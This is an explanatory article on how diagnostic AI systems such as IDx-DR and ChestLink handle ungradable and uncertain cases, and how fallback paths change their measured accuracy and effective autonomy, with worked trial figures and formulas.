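# How Diagnostic AI Systems Route Uncertain and Ungradable Cases, and What This Does to Their Autonomy

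## What happens when a diagnostic AI gives no clear answer

A diagnostic AI system is software that analyzes an image, recording or sample from a patient and reports whether a disease is present. Many advise a clinician, who then decides. Some issue the result themselves, and the patient's next step follows from it without a doctor looking at the image. Neither kind gives a usable result for every patient. How the clinic handles the remaining patients affects their safety and how much of the work the software does alone.

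Screening for diabetic retinopathy is a good example. In this disease, diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which can cause blindness. Suppose a woman with diabetes has a routine visit at her primary care office. An assistant takes two pictures of each retina, and a program on the office computer sends them to a server running IDx-DR, software made by the American company Digital Diagnostics. The software interprets the pictures without an eye doctor.

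Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of the record on which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the 2022 version of the software, lists three possible results. If the software detects "more than mild" retinopathy, the office should refer the patient to an eye care professional. If it does not, the patient should return for screening in 12 months. The third result is "insufficient image quality", for which the record lists no next step.

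For the clearance, Digital Diagnostics ran the new version on data from 850 people in the device's 2018 pivotal trial. It gave a result for 95.18% of them, compared with 96.35% for the previous version, which left 41 people without a result instead of 31. The main change to the analysis software was a new classifier for image quality. The company also changed the assistant's screen to read "exam completed" after repeated failed attempts, so the woman in the example would have a completed exam but no diagnosis.

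### Why a clear answer may be missing

Those 41 people had ungradable inputs, which are images the system rates as too poor to support a result. A small pupil, a cloudy lens or a blink can make an image ungradable.

A borderline score is harder to notice. These systems typically calculate a score for each patient and report "detected" if it reaches a threshold and "not detected" if it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.50, patients who score 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite results on nearly identical evidence. A designer can add an "uncertain" band around the threshold and route the patients in it differently. IDx-DR has no "uncertain" output, so patients near its threshold get one of the two ordinary results.

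Some patients fall outside the system's intended use. The FDA cleared IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with pictures from the Topcon NW400 camera. The software analyzes only the pictures and cannot check medical history, so it could well return a normal-looking result for a teenager or for someone already diagnosed with retinopathy. Office staff have to screen out these patients. They also have to remember that a "not detected" result is no evidence about glaucoma or any other eye disease.

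A technical failure can also prevent the system from giving an answer. The office sends the images to a distant data centre, which sends back the result, and any step in this process can fail. The FDA requires makers of retinal diagnostic software to document how they manage the failure of each component.

A diagnostic AI system abstains when it withholds a result because the input is poor, the score is uncertain or the case is out of scope. The abstention rate is the share of all patients presented to the system who get no result. It includes patients who get none because the system crashed, although a crash is not itself an abstention. Coverage is the share who do get a result. The FDA record uses the term "diagnosability" for coverage, and eye-screening trials often use "imageability" or "gradability". In the 2022 test, coverage was 95.18% and the abstention rate was 4.82%. Coverage can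 be high even when many cases are doubtful, because borderline and out-of-scope patients can go unnoticed among those who got a result.

What the workflow does with a patient after an abstention is the fallback path, and there are four:

- Repeat acquisition: the assistant takes the picture again, or gathers missing information, so that the system can try once more.
- Default referral: the office sends every patient without a result to a specialist, as if the result had been positive.
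- Clinician review: the decision passes to a clinician, who judges the case in the system's place (this handover is called deferral).
- No action: the patient goes home, and nobody follows up.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. For the 2022 version of IDx-DR, Innolitics gives a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%. Prevalence, the share of the tested group who have the disease, depends on the clinic's patients rather than the software, and it affects how likely a result is to be correct. The table applies rounded figures (88% and 90%) to 1,000 patients who all get a result.

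| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present, detected | 88 | 220 |
| Disease present, missed | 12 | 30 |
| Disease absent, flagged anyway | 90 | 75 |
| Disease absent, cleared | 810 | 675 |
| Share of "detected" results that are right | 49% | 75% |
| Share of "not detected" results that are right | 98.5% | 95.7% |

The last two rows show the positive and negative predictive values. The same software is wrong about half of its referrals in one clinic and a quarter in the other. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed patients and raise sensitivity, but it would also cause more false alarms and lower specificity. Raising it does the reverse. A woman with ungradable pictures isn't counted in any of these rows, whether or not her retinas are diseased.

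### How existing scales grade autonomy

The best-known scale of automation comes from cars. *J3016* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. When something breaks or those conditions are about to end, it issues a request to intervene, and a person who has stayed ready takes over. At Level 4, the system needs no one to take over and brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop in a place such as the hard shoulder.

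In driving automation, the fallback is the response when the system cannot finish a drive. SAE International names automated fallback as the primary difference between Levels 3 and 4, so the two levels differ in how the system handles the cases it cannot finish, not in its skill at ordinary driving. Managing the fallback most of the time is not enough for Level 4. If a car can pull over by itself only where there is a free shoulder, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, published jointly with the International Organization for Standardization, places it at Level 3.

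In the eye clinic, the equivalent test would be who acts when the system reports "insufficient image quality". If a doctor has to step in and read the images, the arrangement resembles Level 3. An automatic referral looks more like Level 4, since a Level 4 car may also stop and call roadside assistance and still count as Level 4. The comparison fails once the system stops, because a car parked on the shoulder is more or less no longer a danger, but a patient who goes home unscreened may have a disease that keeps advancing. "No action" is therefore not a minimal risk condition.

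Danielle Bitterman and colleagues adapted the levels of driving automation to medicine in 2020. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists their five degrees: data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. Unanswered cases have a place in this model because the degree depends partly on the backup decision-maker who is meant to be available. It does not depend on how often the backup has to act, so a system that hands over one patient in a hundred and a system that hands over forty could both count as conditional automation.

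*Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) is more explicit about doubtful cases. On its 0-to-4 scale, a Level 3 system acts without continuous oversight but must recognise when its output might be wrong and ask a human for help. The scale assigns the final decision at Level 3 to the AI, which is odd for the patients the system hands over, because a clinician decides their cases. A Level 4 system has no human backup and must handle every situation within its scope. Read strictly, this requirement excludes any system that leaves one eligible patient in twenty without a result.

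The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the code set American doctors use to report and bill their services. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, as revised in May 2026, sorts AI software into three classes by its output and the role of that output in care. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the physician. Augmentative software derives a score, index or category that contributes to managing the patient, but does not draw an independent conclusion. Autonomous software generates the interpretation itself, with no physician involved at the time. The earlier version, AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), gave retinal imaging as its example of autonomous software.

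Neither version has a rule for patients who get no result, because both classify a service by its output. A service can also be labeled "autonomous" even if a physician weighs every recommendation it makes. At the lowest of the three autonomous levels, the software recommends a diagnosis or a course of action, and a physician must use judgment to implement or reject it.

### Does autonomy belong to the device or to the workflow?

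Most of these scales grade a device or the role its designer intended for it. A rival claim is that autonomy belongs to the workflow, not the algorithm. If so, the share of the work that the same software does alone should vary widely between clinics, depending on where they send the cases it can't settle and who reads which cases. If that share hardly varies, autonomy depends mainly on the algorithm, and grading the device is good enough.

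Parts of the claim already have support. Festor and colleagues hold that a system's autonomy can be assessed only with respect to its environment and tasks. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, grades each task separately because one product may work alone at one step and under supervision at the next, though this proposed framework has not yet been validated. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, recommends four dimensions, including how far the workflow can proceed without continuous human input, so that a single label does not hide the differences. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes using clinical context as well as the AI's confidence score to decide which cases the software handles alone. These papers argue about how to classify autonomy,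 but none of them measures the shares.

Two rates, defined for this reference, together measure a deployment's effective autonomy, which is the autonomy it has in practice. The autonomous decision rate is the share of all patients whose next step follows from the system's result with no clinician reading the case. The autonomous closure rate is the share of all patients whose episode ends on the system's result alone, with no clinician judging them at any stage.

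In a hypothetical office that screens 1,000 people, the software detects disease in 170, clears 780 and gives no result for 50, whom the office refers to a specialist by default. Nobody at the office reads the images. The decision rate is 95%, because 950 people take their next step based on the system's result. The 50 default referrals don't count, because those patients were referred for lack of a result. The closure rate is 78%, because only the 780 cleared patients finish without a clinician judging them, while a specialist will examine the 170. In a second hypothetical office with the same device, label and patients, a physician checks the images behind every "not detected" result before the patient leaves, so the decision rate is 17% and the closure rate is zero.

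There is still a serious case for keeping the label unchanged. A regulator approves a product for an intended use. It cannot approve the habits of every office that buys the product, and the manufacturer cannot control them. SAE International takes this position on cars. Its automation levels express design intent and are not measured, because no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A car keeps its level even if the driver falls asleep when he should be ready to take over. SAE International also rules out fractional levels, arguing that they would blur who is responsible for what.

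Liability supports the same conclusion. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous AI as making clinical decisions without human oversight, with the creator assuming medical liability. Patients, insurers and courts need to know before anything goes wrong whether the creator has assumed liability, and they cannot determine this from a percentage that varies between offices and from month to month.

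This is a good argument about what a label is for, but it does not show that the label measures how much work the software does alone. A clinic needs to know that to plan its staffing or safety checks. Regulators also look beyond the algorithm. For retinal diagnostic software, the FDA requires a training programme for the people who take the pictures, a test of whether the training works, and data on how results vary with the user and the camera. An intended use can also include a fallback path, as it does in J3016, where the designer has to decide who performs the fallback before the feature can have a level. The maker of a diagnostic system could likewise state what should happen to a patient without a result, though each clinic would still have to count how many of its patients take that path.

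## Measuring autonomy and accuracy over every patient

Researchers usually evaluate a diagnostic test by comparing it with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the disease, and sorting patients into a table with four cells: true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The table has no cell for patients without a result, so sensitivity and specificity describe only the patients who got one. A clinic must also count the patients without a result to know how safe its arrangement is.

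### A third row for patients without a result

David Simel and three colleagues proposed a remedy in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (1987). They expanded the table to six cells, with a place for results that are neither positive nor negative, and redefined sensitivity and specificity to match. They also defined a "test yield", which is more or less what eye-screening trials call imageability. For a system like IDx-DR, the table looks like this:

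| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | a | b |
| Not detected | c | d |
| No result | e | f |

Each letter is a number of patients, and N is the sum of all six.

Patients can be in the third row for different reasons. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, distinguish invalid results from valid but inconclusive ones. An invalid result comes from a test that didn't work properly, such as one with a contaminated urine sample or a blurred photograph, and a repeat may well succeed. A valid inconclusive result comes from a test that worked but gave a value in the middle range, and a repeat should give much the same value. Shinkins and colleagues would keep the third row for valid inconclusive results and report the invalid ones separately, with their causes. That is sensible for judging a test, but a clinic has to do something with every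 patient without a conclusive result, so a table of its workflow needs all of them in the third row, preferably with the reason noted.

Leaving the row out can greatly change the measured accuracy. Shinkins and colleagues reanalyze a study of CT urography, a scan of the urinary tract, for diagnosing bladder cancer. Of 747 scans, five failed for technical reasons unrelated to cancer, and 111 worked but were inconclusive. Without those 111, the scan had a specificity of 100%, and 99% of its positive results were correct. But doctors would still have to look inside these patients' bladders, so an inconclusive scan leads to the same procedure as a positive one. Counting the inconclusive scans as positives lowers the specificity to 83% and the share of correct positives to 58%. Sensitivity hardly changes, from 94% to 95%.

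### Intention to diagnose

Trials of treatments usually follow the intention-to-treat principle, which means they analyse every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who never took the drug. The equivalent for tests is intention to diagnose, where the analysis includes everyone the doctors set out to diagnose. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the usual, strict version, in which a patient without a clear result counts as a false negative if they have the disease and a false positive if they don't.

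Schütz (2013), in *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, compared the accuracy of coronary CT angiography with unreadable scans left out and with them counted as errors. These scans, which look for narrowed heart arteries, can be hard to read where the vessels have calcified. Of the 120 eligible studies, only 26, with 2,298 patients in total, allowed both calculations. Counting unreadable scans as errors lowered pooled sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7%. It also lowered the positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of disease, from 9.1 to 4.4. Schütz concludes that the stricter count gives a more realistic picture of what the test can do in the clinic.

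Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), however, argue in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* that intention to diagnose makes tests look worse than they are. They assume that results are "missing at random", which here means that a failure may depend on whether the patient has the disease but not on what the test would have reported. If so, the diseased patients who got a result are a representative sample of all diseased patients, and leaving out the others does not bias the estimate of sensitivity. The same holds for specificity.

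They checked this by simulating a test with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity that failed in a tenth of patients. Excluding the failures recovered both values almost exactly, while intention to diagnose underestimated both by about 12% in relative terms. When the failure rate differed between diseased and healthy patients, exclusion distorted the estimated prevalence by 8% to 10%, which also distorted the predictive values. Ma and colleagues reanalysed Schütz's 26 studies with a model that treats unreadable scans as missing data and got a sensitivity of 98.0%.

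Their mathematics is sound, but the assumption is difficult to check because, as Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) point out in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, the reason for missing results cannot be deduced from the data. In eye screening, the assumption could fail because a slightly cloudy lens could both spoil some photographs and hide small lesions in others. The software would then have missed more disease in the patients without a result, had it graded them.

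The two approaches also estimate different things. Ma and colleagues estimate how accurate the test would be if it always produced a reading, which helps in comparing algorithms but is little use to a patient who didn't get a reading. A clinic needs to know what share of all its diseased patients its whole diagnostic process catches, and this depends on what it does with patients who have no result. Strict intention to diagnose doesn't provide that figure either. It treats diseased patients without a result as if the clinic had sent them home, and healthy patients without a result as if it had referred them. No clinic could do this deliberately, because it doesn't know which of these patients are diseased.

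### Formulas for accuracy and autonomy

Calculating the figures for a real workflow takes four more numbers, which describe what the clinic does:

- r: patients with the disease but no result whom the fallback path still gets to a specialist
- s: patients with neither the disease nor a result whom the fallback path does not refer
- k: patients with a result whose case a clinician reads before the next step
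- m: patients with a "not detected" result whom a clinician judges at any stage

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coverage | (a + b + c + d) / N |
| Abstention rate | (e + f) / N |
| Sensitivity, patients with a result | a / (a + c) |
| Specificity, patients with a result | d / (b + d) |
| Sensitivity, all patients | (a + r) / (a + c + e) |
| Specificity, all patients | (d + s) / (b + d + f) |
| Autonomous decision rate | (a + b + c + d − k) / N |
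| Autonomous closure rate | (c + d − m) / N |

Under default referral, r equals e and s is zero. If the clinic takes no action, r is zero and s equals f. With clinician review, r and s depend on how well the clinician judges these cases. Repeat acquisition moves patients out of the third row, so the clinic should fill in the table after the last attempt.

The closure formula assumes that everyone with a "detected" result sees a specialist. A high closure rate is not good in itself, because the formula includes c, the diseased patients whom the software wrongly cleared. Their episodes also end on the software's result alone.

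A clinic can calculate the two autonomy rates from its own logs, because they don't require knowing who has the disease. Accuracy over all patients is much harder to measure, because someone has to establish the true diagnosis of the patients the software cleared and of those it gave no result. Few clinics do this routinely, so the evidence usually has to come from a trial.

### The IDx-DR pivotal trial

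The trial behind IDx-DR is one of the few with enough published detail to fill all six cells. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that ten American primary care sites enrolled 900 people between January and July 2017. All were at least 22 years old and had diabetes, with no symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The manufacturer, then called IDx, funded the study. The FDA authorised the device in April 2018, partly on these results, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI to be authorised in any field of medicine.

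Existing staff at each site operated the camera after four hours of training. None had photographed eyes before. The software checked the quality of each set of pictures within seconds, and if it was insufficient, the operator could try again, up to three attempts in all. After a third failure, the patient received eye drops to dilate the pupils, and the operator had three more attempts. If those also failed, the final output was "insufficient quality."

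Certified photographers then took a separate set of wide-field stereo photographs and a cross-sectional scan of each retina. Three readers at a specialist centre graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. These grades were the reference standard.

Only 64.7% of participants completed the software's protocol on the first attempt. Another 8.5% needed one retry, and 3.2% needed two. A further 19.7% needed three retries, the third being the first attempt after the dilating eye drops, and 3.9% needed four or five. In total, 23.6% needed dilation to get a result.

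Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed all procedures and 819 entered the main analysis. The other 73 fall into two groups: 40 had no complete reference grading, and 33 had a grading but no result from the software. Abràmoff and colleagues compare the 73 with the 819:

| | Analysed (819) | Not analysed (73) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or older | 30.9% | 47.9% |
| Black | 28.2% | 46.6% |
| Cloudy lens, or lens that graders could not assess | 10.4% | 47.9% |

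The paper reports a significant difference only for the lens, and none for mean age or race. But in its own counts, the gaps in the first two rows are each about three standard errors wide, which is hard to attribute to chance. These gaps don't reflect the software's abstentions alone, because more than half of the 73 were missing the reference grading, and a cloudy lens can spoil the reference photographs too. The paper gives no separate breakdown for the 33.

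Of those 33 people, 10 (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of the people who got a result. With so few people, the true share among those without a result could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 47%. The regulatory records also give different counts. The original authorisation record, in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), lists 33 people without a result in one place and 38 in another. The 2022 record, also copied by Innolitics, lists 31, of whom only 5 had the disease. It is therefore unclear whether people without a result were more or less likely than others to have retinopathy.

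### The same patients under two fallback paths

The published counts for the 852 people with a reference grading fill the table as follows:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| No result | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

In the trial, the software's output went to a research organisation and nobody at the sites acted on it. The next table shows what would happen to the 33 under two fallback paths if an office instead followed every result without a clinician reading the images.

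| | Patients with a result | All patients, default referral | All patients, no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173/198 (87.4%) | 183/208 (88.0%) | 173/208 (83.2%) |
| Specificity | 556/621 (89.5%) | 556/644 (86.3%) | 579/644 (89.9%) |
| Patients referred | 238 | 271 | 238 |
| Diseased patients not referred | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| Autonomous decision rate | | 819/852 (96.1%) | 819/852 (96.1%) |
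| Autonomous closure rate | | 581/852 (68.2%) | 581/852 (68.2%) |

Default referral sends 33 more people to a specialist and finds the disease in 10 of them. Without follow-up, those 10 go home undiagnosed, but specificity is higher because the 23 healthy people count as correctly not referred. According to the label in Innolitics' copy of the 2018 record, staff should always retest a patient without a result immediately or refer them to an eye care provider, and a patient who still has no result after dilation may have sight-threatening retinopathy.

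Reporting both columns is also one way to follow the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), which warns that discarding equivocal results will probably bias the figures. It suggests calculating performance twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. For a screening office, the first calculation corresponds to referring everyone without a result, and the second to referring none of them.

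The autonomy rates are the same in both columns, and sending the 33 to a clinician for review would not change them. They measure how much the software decides alone, not whether the other patients receive care, so a clinic should never report them without the accuracy figures.

Retries and dilation raise coverage a lot. According to the 2022 record from Innolitics, the 2018 version of the software had coverage of 62.7% on the first undilated images (533 of 850 people) and 96.4% after the full protocol. An office that made one undilated attempt and referred everyone who didn't get a result would have coverage of about 63% with the same software and patients. So about a third of the patients whom the software can handle alone depend on staff being willing to try again. This directly supports the claim that autonomy is partly a property of the workflow, although the evidence comes from a single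 trial with a strict protocol. Coverage in routine care, for example in Stanford's clinics, has to be measured separately.

These figures illustrate the method and are not a forecast for an ordinary office. Partway through, the investigators enriched the sample by recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, to have enough disease to measure sensitivity. Of the 198 diseased people with a result, 101 came from this group. Of the 500 analysed participants recruited in the ordinary way, 97 (19.4%) had the disease, compared with 24.2% of all 819. The paper's headline specificity of 90.7% is statistically corrected for the enrichment, while the table above uses the raw counts.

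Prevalence affects the closure rate because healthier populations get more "not detected" results. If sensitivity, specificity and coverage stayed as they were in the trial, the closure rate would be about 72% at the 19.4% prevalence and about 79% at 10%. Two offices with the same equipment and workflow can therefore have different closure rates, so any comparison between offices has to account for prevalence before attributing the difference to workflow.

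### Worst-case imputation

Imputation means filling in a missing value by assumption. The EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, part of a guideline on reporting diagnostic studies, describes two extremes. The worst case counts every missing result as an error, which is the strict form of intention to diagnose, and the best case counts every missing result as correct.

For the 852 people in the trial, sensitivity is 83.2% and specificity is 86.3% in the worst case, compared with 88.0% and 89.9% in the best case. All four numbers appear in the table of fallback paths. The worst case combines the sensitivity of no action with the specificity of default referral, and the best case combines the sensitivity of default referral with the specificity of no action. The two cases are therefore bounds that neither fallback path reaches on both measures.

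This is very useful as a lower bound, because an office's sensitivity in this sample could not have been below 83.2%, whatever it did with the 33 people. The gap between the lowest and highest possible sensitivity, 4.8 percentage points, is the share of diseased people who got no result. It would be far wider for a system that abstained more often. The EQUATOR Network notes that some tests give indeterminate results in up to 40% of cases. If a system caught 87.4% of the diseased patients it assessed but gave no result to 40% of them, its overall sensitivity could be anything from 52% to 92%, and would depend more on the fallback path than on the algorithm.

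The worst case can also expose an improvement that comes partly from answering fewer people. Innolitics' 2022 record gives the figures with and without it for the old and new versions of IDx-DR:

| | 2018 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| People without a result | 31 | 41 |
| Sensitivity, patients with a result | 87.4% | 87.7% |
| Specificity, patients with a result | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| Sensitivity, worst case | 85.2% | 84.2% |
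| Specificity, worst case | 85.9% | 85.5% |

The new version's sensitivity is slightly higher among the people it assessed, but slightly lower when those it couldn't assess count as errors. It flagged 171 diseased people instead of 173, and wrongly cleared 24 instead of 25. These differences are too small to establish that either version is better, but they show that a manufacturer can raise the reported sensitivity while the software finds fewer cases. Under default referral, the new version has slightly higher sensitivity (179 of 203 diseased people reach a specialist, against 178) because the office refers the extra people the new version couldn't assess.

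Worst-case imputation is biased against abstention. It scores an abstention as a wrong answer, so guessing instead can never lower a system's score. A developer who optimized only for this score would have a reason to remove the quality check, even though a "no result" followed by a referral is much safer than a false "not detected". Worst-case imputation also treats all missed disease alike, whether the patient has moderate retinopathy or is about to lose her sight.

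The worst-case figure is also uncertain because the sample is small. The 2018 version's worst-case sensitivity of 85.2% has a 95% confidence interval from 79.6% to 89.8%. That range is wider than the gap between the worst and best cases, so an office's true sensitivity could be below the "worst case" by chance alone, or because its patients differ from those in the trial.

Readers also need to check which missing values a worst-case analysis covers. In the one Abràmoff and colleagues report, sensitivity falls to 80.7% on the assumption that the software was wrong about all 40 people without a complete reference grading. The analysis excludes the 33 people for whom the software gave no result, as well as patients who never reach the camera.

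## Deciding which results the system may issue alone

Even if a system produces a result for 96% of patients, clinicians can still read some of those cases. Someone has to choose which results the system may issue without a clinician reading the case. The four designs below differ mainly in who can notice a wrong result, and when.

| Design | The software clears a patient who has the disease | The software flags a healthy patient |
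|---|---|---|
| Every result stands | Nobody notices until the next screening or the first symptoms | A specialist can notice at the referral visit |
| Only confident normal results stand | Nobody notices until the next screening or the first symptoms | A clinician can notice before the result goes out |
| Confident results at both ends stand | Nobody notices a confident error, but a clinician can catch a doubtful one | A specialist can notice a confident error at the referral visit, and a clinician can catch a doubtful one earlier |
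| No result stands, but the score sets how many people read the case | One or two clinicians can notice before the result goes out | One or two clinicians can notice before the result goes out |

A system has one-sided autonomy if it can issue only normal results without human review. It can then close a case but cannot refer anyone for further tests on its own. A system that can also issue positive results without review, such as IDx-DR, has two-sided autonomy. This is fairly safe in eye screening, where a positive result leads to an examination, but it would be much riskier if a positive result led straight to treatment.

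The autonomous decision rate for the 852 people in the IDx-DR trial was 96.1%, assuming that every result stands without a clinician's review. If an office lets only the 581 "not detected" results stand and has a clinician read the other 271 cases, the rate falls to 68.2%, the same as the closure rate.

Having clinicians read the flagged cases could spare some of the 65 healthy people a needless referral, but it cannot help the 25 diseased people whom the software cleared. It can even increase the number of missed cases, because a reader may overrule a correct "detected" result. When the software may issue only normal results without a reader, a patient counts as positive only if the software flags the case and the reader confirms it. Compared with clinicians reading every case in the same way, this design can therefore only lower sensitivity and raise specificity, unless the designer adds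 something else.

### Delegation criteria beyond confidence

Many proposals use the software's confidence score to choose the cases it handles alone. CoDoC, for example, accepts the software's prediction, positive or negative, when confidence is high and otherwise defers to a clinician. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* objects that this ignores how much each decision matters, since some decisions need a human even when the software is confident. Confidence scores are also unreliable, because neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers and researchers have not agreed on the best way to calculate confidence.

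Jia and colleagues would send each case down one of three pathways. In "AI only", the software's prediction is final. In "clinician only", the software makes no prediction and a clinician decides, as happens after a deferral. In "clinician and AI together", the clinician sees the prediction and the reasons for it, then decides. Six factors determine the pathway. The paper applies them to COBIx, software that sorts biopsies of the large bowel into one normal and four abnormal categories:

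| Factor | How it could apply to bowel biopsies |
|---|---|
| Type of task | COBIx handles only adult colon and rectum samples with a standard stain. Slides that are blurred, folded or from other tissue go to a pathologist. |
| Clinical context | A pathologist reads the slide if the patient has had a transplant and may have a rare complication that COBIx never learned to detect. |
| Criticality of the decision | Even a small area of possible cancer makes the slide abnormal, and a pathologist must see it. |
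| Confidence score | Only a confident "normal" can stand. Pathologists read the doubtful slides and can ask for the prediction. |
| Failure modes of the AI | If COBIx proved poor at detecting a particular infection, a doctor's suspicion of it would send the slide to a pathologist. |
| Failure modes of humans | Not used here, because the cases that pathologists find hard are variable and poorly defined. |

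The most useful rule in this example compares COBIx's reading of the biopsy with what the doctor saw in the bowel through a camera while collecting it. The software closes the case only if it is confident that the biopsy is normal and the doctor saw nothing abnormal. If the doctor did see something abnormal, a pathologist reviews the slide. About 30% to 40% of these biopsies are normal, so the "AI only" pathway could take no more than roughly that share, and each extra rule reduces it. The paper describes a possible workflow and reports no results from using it.

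The objection about criticality is strongest against two-sided designs. A design that issues only normal results on its own already sends every suspected abnormality to a clinician, but it still lacks information that isn't in the image. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal.

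Jia and colleagues also give a reason to let some results stand without a clinician's approval. A clinician who must approve every output can become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for the software's errors without understanding it well enough to catch them. Leaving the clinician out of the easy cases avoids this problem there, although whoever audits those cases could face it instead.

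### Normal chest X-rays

Chest X-rays account for around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, according to Nash and colleagues, and Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. ChestLink, made by Oxipit, was the first product to get a European CE mark for autonomously reporting chest X-rays that show no abnormality.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients. AuntMinnie's *ai autonomous reporting could improve workflows* reported that ChestLink could remove up to 28% of normal X-rays from the workload, and quoted Louis Plesner as saying that the team found no major mistake. The full counts appear in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 studies. ChestLink cleared 120 of 429 normal X-rays and 10 of 1,100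 abnormal ones, so it would have closed 130 cases, or 8.5% of the total, and one in 13 of those was abnormal. The review lists 28% as the share of all X-rays closed, but that is the share of normal ones, so readers should check what such percentages refer to.

In 2024, Plesner and colleagues studied another product, Annalise Enterprise CXR, on 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals. Two radiologists labeled 730 of the X-rays "unremarkable", according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*. HCPLive's *ai tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray* reports that the software could rule out 24.5% to 52.7%. If these are percentages of the unremarkable X-rays, as the 28% was of normal ones, the software would close between 9% and 20% of all cases.

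A Dutch study found many more errors. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, Schalekamp and colleagues ran software on 1,670 X-rays from two hospitals. At a cautious threshold, the software marked 314 as normal, but 60 of these (19%) were abnormal by the reference standard. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold, it marked 753 as normal, and 311 of these (41%) were abnormal. The study left out another 410 bedside, children's and incomplete X-rays from the hospitals. If these are included in the total, the cautious threshold would remove 15.1% of the hospitals' chest X-rays from the workload instead of 18.8%.

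The Danish and Dutch error rates may differ partly because there is no consensus on what counts as "normal". An old scar could count as abnormal in one study and unremarkable in another. A clinic that buys such a system needs the manufacturer's definition, because it affects how many cases the system closes and how many misses it appears to make.

Most of these patients came from hospitals, where disease is common. The three largest datasets in the review by Vasilev and colleagues come from screening, and the last two rows of this table are calculated from its counts:

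| | Russia | United Arab Emirates | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 575,549 | 1,309,443 | 1,012,851 |
| Share closed by the software | 54.8% | 71.5% | 99.8% |
| Abnormal X-rays among those closed | 290 | 749 | 1,011 |
| Misses per 1,000 closed cases | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Share of all abnormal X-rays missed | 0.1% | 3.8% | 33% |

All three systems missed about one abnormality per 1,000 closed cases, yet the software in India missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Only 3 in 1,000 people there had an abnormal X-ray, so even software that cleared everyone would have missed only three per 1,000. A low miss rate among closed cases is therefore weak evidence of safety where disease is rare.

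The Russian result looks too good to be accurate. The review lists 260,058 correctly flagged X-rays and no false alarms. Its counts also imply that 45% of the people screened had an abnormality, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The counts probably treat every flagged X-ray as truly abnormal, which would make the share of abnormal X-rays missed look smaller than it was. Vasilev and colleagues conclude in the review that such systems are ready for clinical practice, but only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and the larger was the Russian study, which Vasilev also led.

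The law also limits this design. In Britain, a human must sign off the report on any image made with ionising radiation, so Nash and colleagues conclude that autonomous reporting is currently illegal there, despite ChestLink's CE mark. Patients would also need a way to opt out, because data protection law lets people refuse significant decisions made solely by a machine. In the United States, the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation in June 2026 to First Read, Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The designation is meant to speed up review and is not a clearance.

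### Screening mammograms

European breast-screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, so software can save work by deciding which mammograms need only one reader, without closing any case itself. In the Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported mammography, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, people read every case, so both autonomy rates are zero. The results can support using software to help radiologists or allocate their time, but they are not evidence about mammograms that no person reads.

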